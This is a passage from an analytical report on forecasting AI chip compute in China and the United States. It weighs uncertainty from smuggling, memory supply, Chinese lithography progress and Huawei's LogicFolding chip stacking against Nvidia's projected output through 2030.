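Uncertainty about new chips has the largest effect on the Chinese total, mainly because nobody knows how many H200s the US and Chinese governments will let through. Smuggling has only the third-largest effect, although it has by far the widest ratio between high and low estimates. The US forecast depends mostly on how much Nvidia produces. America's share of the world's chips matters much less, since published figures range only from 71%, in Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, to 75%.

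The range in the row for installed American chips is probably too wide, because Nvidia's disclosures rule out much of it. Errors for different chip models would also partly cancel if they were independent. But Epoch AI infers sales of Nvidia and AMD chips from revenue, so one wrong assumption about prices can skew the estimates for several models at once.

### What correlated errors do to the ranking

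The range for China's total is wider if the errors are correlated, meaning that they tend to occur together. For example, if the US government tightened its rules on both chip sales and rentals, new chips and remote access would fall together. With correlated errors, the top of the range would be about 2.0 times the bottom, compared with about 1.6 times if the errors were independent.

The two inputs could also move in opposite directions. If Chinese companies rented fewer chips whenever they could import more, the two errors would nearly cancel, and the total would vary by a factor of only 1.12. Smuggling would then be the largest uncertainty in the Chinese forecast. Ranking the inputs separately can therefore misidentify which one matters most.

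Epoch AI's model of smuggled chips on sale in China splits 2025 into the periods before, during and after the US block on H20 sales. If the estimates for each period were drawn independently, high ones would often offset low ones and the range for the year would be too narrow. Epoch AI therefore correlates the periods by multiplying all three by a shared random factor, which can raise or lower the year's total about 2.3-fold at the ends of the factor's 90% range.

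### Why a 2030 forecast has a different ranking

Today's stock of chips hardly matters to a forecast for 2030. If the world's compute grew 2.5-fold a year from the end of 2026, the chips already in place then would make up less than 3% of the total by the end of 2030, so even a large error in estimates of past smuggling would barely change the forecast.

Growth rates matter much more. Assuming 2.5-fold annual growth instead of 2.1-fold raises the result by 19% after one year and doubles it after four. The next table compares two plausible values for each input to a 2030 forecast.

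| Forecast | Input | Larger result ÷ smaller |
|---|---|---|
| China | US sells China none of Nvidia's output, or 26% of it | 3–8 |
| China | HBM yield stays at 25%, or reaches 70% | 2.8 |
| China | HBM wafers grow tenfold from the end of 2026, or 18-fold | 1.8 |
| United States | Nvidia's output grows 2.1-fold a year, or 2.5-fold | 2.0 |
| Both | Chip speed doubles every 2.3 years, or every 1.4 | 2.2 |
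| Both, if electricity is the limit | Efficiency improves 26% a year, or 40% | 1.5 |

The figure in the first row comes from IFP's scenarios for 2026 and depends on how many chips China would otherwise smuggle. It would shrink if Huawei's output grew, because imports would then be a smaller part of China's supply. The rows also overlap, since faster chips are one reason Nvidia's output grows.

All of these choices matter more than the 90% interval around the long-run trend in chip speed, which changes a four-year forecast by a factor of only 1.3.

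### Testing whether Nvidia stays ahead

A claim can hold despite very large errors if its margin is wide enough. Epoch AI claims that Huawei will not match Nvidia's output by 2030, and has published several scenarios that help to test this.

One test of the conclusion that Huawei will make far less compute than Nvidia sets every input to the value least favourable to that conclusion, using the high end of the 90% interval for Huawei and the low end for Nvidia. Huawei would still make at most 6% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. With only Chinese HBM, it would remain more than 20 times behind through 2028, compared with about 100 times in the central estimate for 2028. True values can fall outside a 90% interval, but they would have to fall very far outside these to close the gap.

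A forecaster can also work backwards to find the value at which the claim would become false. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100e, which is still only 12 to 18% of Nvidia's 2028 output. That case already assumes 2 million memory wafers a month, although some estimates put China's capacity at 1.4 million. If China used all of those wafers for HBM instead of 30% of them, and made no memory for phones or PCs, Huawei would reach 40 to 60 million H100e.

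Huawei would also have to cut the memory on each accelerator to match the 100 million or so that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028. Epoch AI assumes 384 gigabytes for Huawei's 2030 chip, and Huawei would have to reduce that to between about 150 and 230 to break even. It would then need 25 million of these chips. If their silicon area grows in line with their assumed speed, SMIC would have to process more than 150,000 advanced wafers a month even if every die worked. That is about twice the capacity SemiAnalysis expects SMIC to have in 2027.

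Even that would only match Nvidia's output of two years earlier. If Nvidia's output kept growing 2.1-fold a year after 2028, it would reach about 440 million H100e in 2030, and Huawei's 12 to 18 million would be 3 to 4% of that.

A deliberately extreme scenario is useful when nobody can agree on a plausible range, as with smuggling, where the evidence is poor. Epoch AI supposes that in 2028 Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supply. At a low price of $15 per gigabyte, the smuggled memory would cost over $40 billion, more than the world spent on HBM in 2025. Huawei's output would rise from about 1 million H100e to 11 million, or 11% of Nvidia's.

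The smuggled supply would roughly close the gap in usable HBM, so memory would no longer be the main problem. The result is so low because Nvidia would still get about nine times as much compute from each gigabyte.

Each of these scenarios changes only part of the forecast, so they also need testing together. Adding the 10 million H100e from smuggled memory to the top of the 2030 range gives 28 million, which is still less than a third of Nvidia's 2028 output.

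Huawei also remains behind Nvidia by memory bandwidth, with output from Chinese HBM at about 3% of Nvidia's in 2028 instead of 1%. Software is more disputed. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes Huawei's software ecosystem as mature and well developed, while Epoch AI considers it years behind Nvidia's. The H100e comparison already credits both companies' chips with their full rated speed, so if Shan and Patel are right, Huawei's figure stays the same rather than falling further.

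The last test compares independent methods, but the evidence is weaker. The Council on Foreign Relations used Huawei's chip production to estimate Huawei's compute at 2 to 4% of Nvidia's for 2026 and 2027, close to the result of Epoch AI's memory model for 2026. Both estimates relied partly on SemiAnalysis, so they could share its mistakes. The match between ChinaTalk's two estimates of China's total compute is also weak evidence.

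Epoch AI also estimates how much memory and packaging the industry uses, but it starts from its own estimates of chip sales. An error in those estimates would carry over, so a match between the two datasets isn't independent confirmation. The share of memory supply that its model can't assign to known chips is more informative. It rose to about 38% in late 2024, which fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling HBM before the export controls.

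### Which kinds of claims are firmest?

People often quote one forecast in support of several claims, some of which are much easier to overturn than others.

| Kind of claim | Example | What could overturn it | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Nvidia will outproduce Huawei through 2030 | A collapse in Nvidia's output | Very firm |
| Binding limit | Memory limits Huawei's production | A redesigned chip, or a faster increase in memory output | Firm for about a year |
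| Direction | Huawei is catching up with Nvidia | Counting other sources of memory | Depends on the case |
| Size | Nvidia makes 26 times as much compute as Huawei | Ordinary errors in yield or chip counts | Within a factor of about two |
| Date | China will have commercial EUV machines by the late 2030s | One breakthrough or delay, or a different definition | Weak |

A claim about which country has more compute can be correct even if the estimated totals are wrong. America's total of about 14 million H100e could fall by more than half and still exceed 4.8 million, the top of ChinaTalk's range for China.

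Even the direction of a trend can depend on what the forecaster includes. If only Chinese HBM is counted, Huawei's gap with Nvidia shrinks from about 200-fold in 2026 to 100-fold in 2028. Adding the stockpile, smuggled memory and the 950PR reduces the 2026 gap to 26-fold, but if those other sources ran out by 2028, the gap would then grow to 100-fold. To keep it at 26-fold, Huawei would need about 3.8 million H100e in 2028, almost four times what Epoch AI expects from Chinese HBM. Whether Huawei narrows the gap over these two years therefore depends on memory supplies that nobody can forecast well.

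The ranking can hold even if a forecast is wrong about which input limits production. Epoch AI notes that if processor wafers or packaging run short before memory does, its figures for Huawei become upper limits. Huawei would then be even further behind.

Dates are the hardest to get right, partly because the dates people give can refer to different events. The Chinese government wants its prototype EUV machine to produce chips by 2028, but sources who spoke to Reuters thought 2030 was more realistic. A forecast of commercial EUV production in the late 2030s is consistent with both dates, because years can pass between a machine's first chips and large-scale production.

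### Where a claim that looks robust can fail

Every scenario so far gives Huawei more or better chips and assumes that Nvidia's suppliers keep working. A war or blockade around Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of its chips, could stop most of Nvidia's production. Even extreme assumptions about Huawei's memory supply don't account for this risk. Huawei would outproduce Nvidia in 2026 if Nvidia's output fell by more than 96%. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, a fall of 82 to 88% from Nvidia's 2028 level would be enough.

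Export policy could let China match the United States in new compute even if Huawei's production does not match Nvidia's, because the national comparison also depends on who buys Nvidia's chips. In IFP's most extreme export scenario, China acquires slightly more new compute in 2026 than the United States does.

The case for Huawei staying behind is much weaker for 2035 than for 2030. Suppose Huawei produces 15 million H100e in 2030 and Nvidia 440 million. To catch up by 2035, Huawei's annual growth factor would have to be about twice Nvidia's. If Nvidia's output instead stayed at its 2028 level of 100 million, Huawei could catch up by growing 46% a year. Nvidia's growth will probably slow at some point. Epoch AI notes that spending on AI infrastructure is approaching $1 trillion a year, and that faster growth in compute would require dramatic economic changes. Electricity could also become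 a tighter limit in the United States than in China.

### Could Chinese lithography close the gap?

The strongest reason to expect China to catch up eventually is that it may learn to make its own lithography machines, which use light to project circuit patterns onto wafers. The Dutch company ASML dominates the market. Its immersion DUV (deep ultraviolet) machines shine light through a thin film of water, and chipmakers can use them to reach 7 nm by exposing each layer of the chip several times. Its EUV (extreme ultraviolet) machines print finer patterns, but export controls have kept them out of China since 2019. More DUV machines would let China make more of the kinds of chips it makes today, while EUV would let it fit more transistors on each wafer.

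*A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) uses ASML's history to estimate when China might reach the same stages. DUV took 30 years to go from the first research machine in 1988 to TSMC's commercial 7 nm production in 2018. The main Chinese lithography company, SMEE, began in 2002, so the same interval gives 2032, which is the earliest date in the paper's range. Its estimates cluster around 2035. For EUV, the paper adds 12 to 14 years to the 2025 date of the Chinese prototype, which gives 2037 to 2039.

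Five weeks later, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion DUV machines. These machines are a long way from the large-scale commercial production of 7 nm chips that Low and colleagues had forecast, although ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) presented the news as an embarrassment for the forecast.

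Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) reports planned output of about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML delivers about 130 immersion systems in a typical year. Chinese chipmakers will use the first domestic machines for testing, and many critical parts still come from Japan. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, so 25 domestic machines would add about 14% to that total, even if they worked as well as ASML's. The news makes a date in the early 2030s more plausible, but it doesn't refute the forecast.

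Low and colleagues list reasons why China could beat ASML's timetable. Chinese engineers know which approaches worked, so they can avoid the failed ones that ASML spent time on, such as using xenon instead of tin to produce EUV light. Former ASML employees have helped build the Chinese prototype. The government can pay for research that private suppliers would consider too risky, and AI may speed up some of the work.

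Other differences from ASML point to a later date. ASML relied on suppliers that already led their fields, such as Zeiss for optics, and worked closely with TSMC. Chinese suppliers are less experienced, and Chinese chipmakers have preferred ASML's machines whenever they could get them. Chinese producers supply less than 1% of the light-sensitive coatings for two older types of DUV lithography. One missing material can delay an otherwise finished machine or leave it dependent on imports.

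The EUV light source alone still needs a lot of work. Tom's Hardware reports that one Chinese research group has reached about 100 watts, compared with roughly 600 in ASML's production machines. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) describes a start-up's prototype that is three to five years from mass production. As of August, the government-backed machine in Shenzhen had produced EUV light but hadn't exposed a wafer.

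The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, could also set China back. It would ban ASML and others from servicing immersion machines at leading Chinese chipmakers. China makes all its advanced chips with these machines, so poor maintenance could reduce output before domestic replacements are ready.

### Huawei's plan to stack logic

In May, Huawei (2026) announced another plan for improving its chips without EUV. The design, called LogicFolding, spreads a processor's circuits over stacked layers of silicon, and Huawei aims to use it to reach the transistor density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031. Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) notes that success would contradict the industry consensus that mass-producing chips at 5 nm and below requires EUV.

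The transistors would stay the same size. Huawei joins two dies face to face through tiny copper pads, a technique called hybrid bonding, and divides the total number of transistors in both layers by the area of one. Signals can take a short vertical path instead of a long wire across the chip, which saves time and power.

The first product to use LogicFolding is a phone chip. *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test* (Li, 2026) gives Huawei's figures as a 55% increase in density and a 41% cut in power for the main processor cores. Epoch AI found that the power saving applies when the chip runs more slowly than its predecessor, so buyers can't get it together with the advertised 13% gain in peak speed. *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei's LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* (Downing, 2026) describes a teardown that found mostly cache memory and connections to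 other parts on the lower die, so Huawei has stacked much less of the processor's logic than the name suggests.

Many analysts doubt that LogicFolding is new. *Huawei’s Strategic Assault on Moore’s Law* (Hutcheson, 2026) calls it rebranded advanced packaging and says that cost and heat have held back similar ideas for five decades. The analyst Ian Cutress thinks Huawei's comparison with 1.4 nm processes mixes unrelated measures, according to Zafar's *Cut Off From EUV By US Sanctions, Huawei Is Redefining Moore’s Law*.

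In September, He Tingbo, Huawei's semiconductor chief, responded to the objection about heat by arguing that wires use much of a chip's power, so shorter wires can offset the heat from packing transistors more tightly (summarised in Zhou, 2026, *Huawei's "Chip Queen" Explains Why Her Chip Overtaking Plan Can Succeed Technically*). Huawei's measurements show the folded phone chip running cooler than its flat predecessor. That is good evidence for a phone chip, which uses about 10 watts, but weaker evidence for an Ascend, which uses hundreds.

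Large dies also make stacking harder. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's phone chip example, about half of two-die stacks would work if the dies were the size of that chip, but only about 1% would work if they measured 800 square millimetres. Huawei could avoid much of this loss by testing the dies first and bonding only good ones. A wafer with 11 good large dies would then supply about five stacks before bonding failures, instead of fewer than one. US export controls don't cover the machines for that kind of bonding.

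Huawei plans its first Ascend with LogicFolding for 2030, while Nvidia reportedly plans to stack logic in its Feynman generation in 2028, using a much denser process. If both of Feynman's layers use TSMC's 1.6 nm process, the chip will have over 500 million transistors per square millimetre of its footprint, compared with 137 million for Huawei's best unstacked Ascend. Huawei's roadmap for folded phone chips reaches 400 million in 2031.

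Stacking also raises a country's total compute less than it raises the speed of each chip. Two layers need twice as much silicon as one, so stacking doesn't increase the number of transistors per wafer. Shorter wires may let the transistors run faster, and a more powerful processor could make better use of scarce memory. But a large increase in China's total would require more wafers, better yields or smaller transistors. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) considers a plan in which SMIC doubles its wafer output and Chinese designers join smaller dies through advanced packaging. That plan could add more total compute than LogicFolding if memory production keeps up.

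### Wording a result as a claim or a projection

Forecasters can present Epoch AI's work on 2030 in two ways. One is a robust claim:

Huawei will produce less AI compute than Nvidia, measured by rated throughput, in every year through 2030 unless Nvidia loses most of its production.

The other is a conditional projection:

Huawei will produce 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030 if China starts 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of that year and uses 30% of them for HBM, and if Huawei's 2030 chip has 384 gigabytes of memory and eight times the throughput of the Ascend 950.

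The robust claim contains no estimate of Huawei's output, so a planner couldn't use it to work out how much electricity Chinese data centers will need. The projection gives a number, but only for a case that Epoch AI chose because it was optimistic. Shortening it to "Huawei will produce about 15 million H100e in 2030" would misrepresent that optimistic case as a prediction.

The same mistake is easy to make with shares. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that China's share of world AI compute, measured in gigawatts, will rise from about 11% to 15% by 2031. The 15% is an assumption about gigawatts, so it can't be quoted as a finding or applied to compute measured in H100e.

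A conditional projection is easier to update if it names events that would change its assumptions. For Chinese lithography, Tom's Hardware suggests watching for production wafers from a domestic DUV machine with published speed and yield, for deliveries close to the 20 machines planned in 2027, and for a first wafer from the EUV prototype before 2028.
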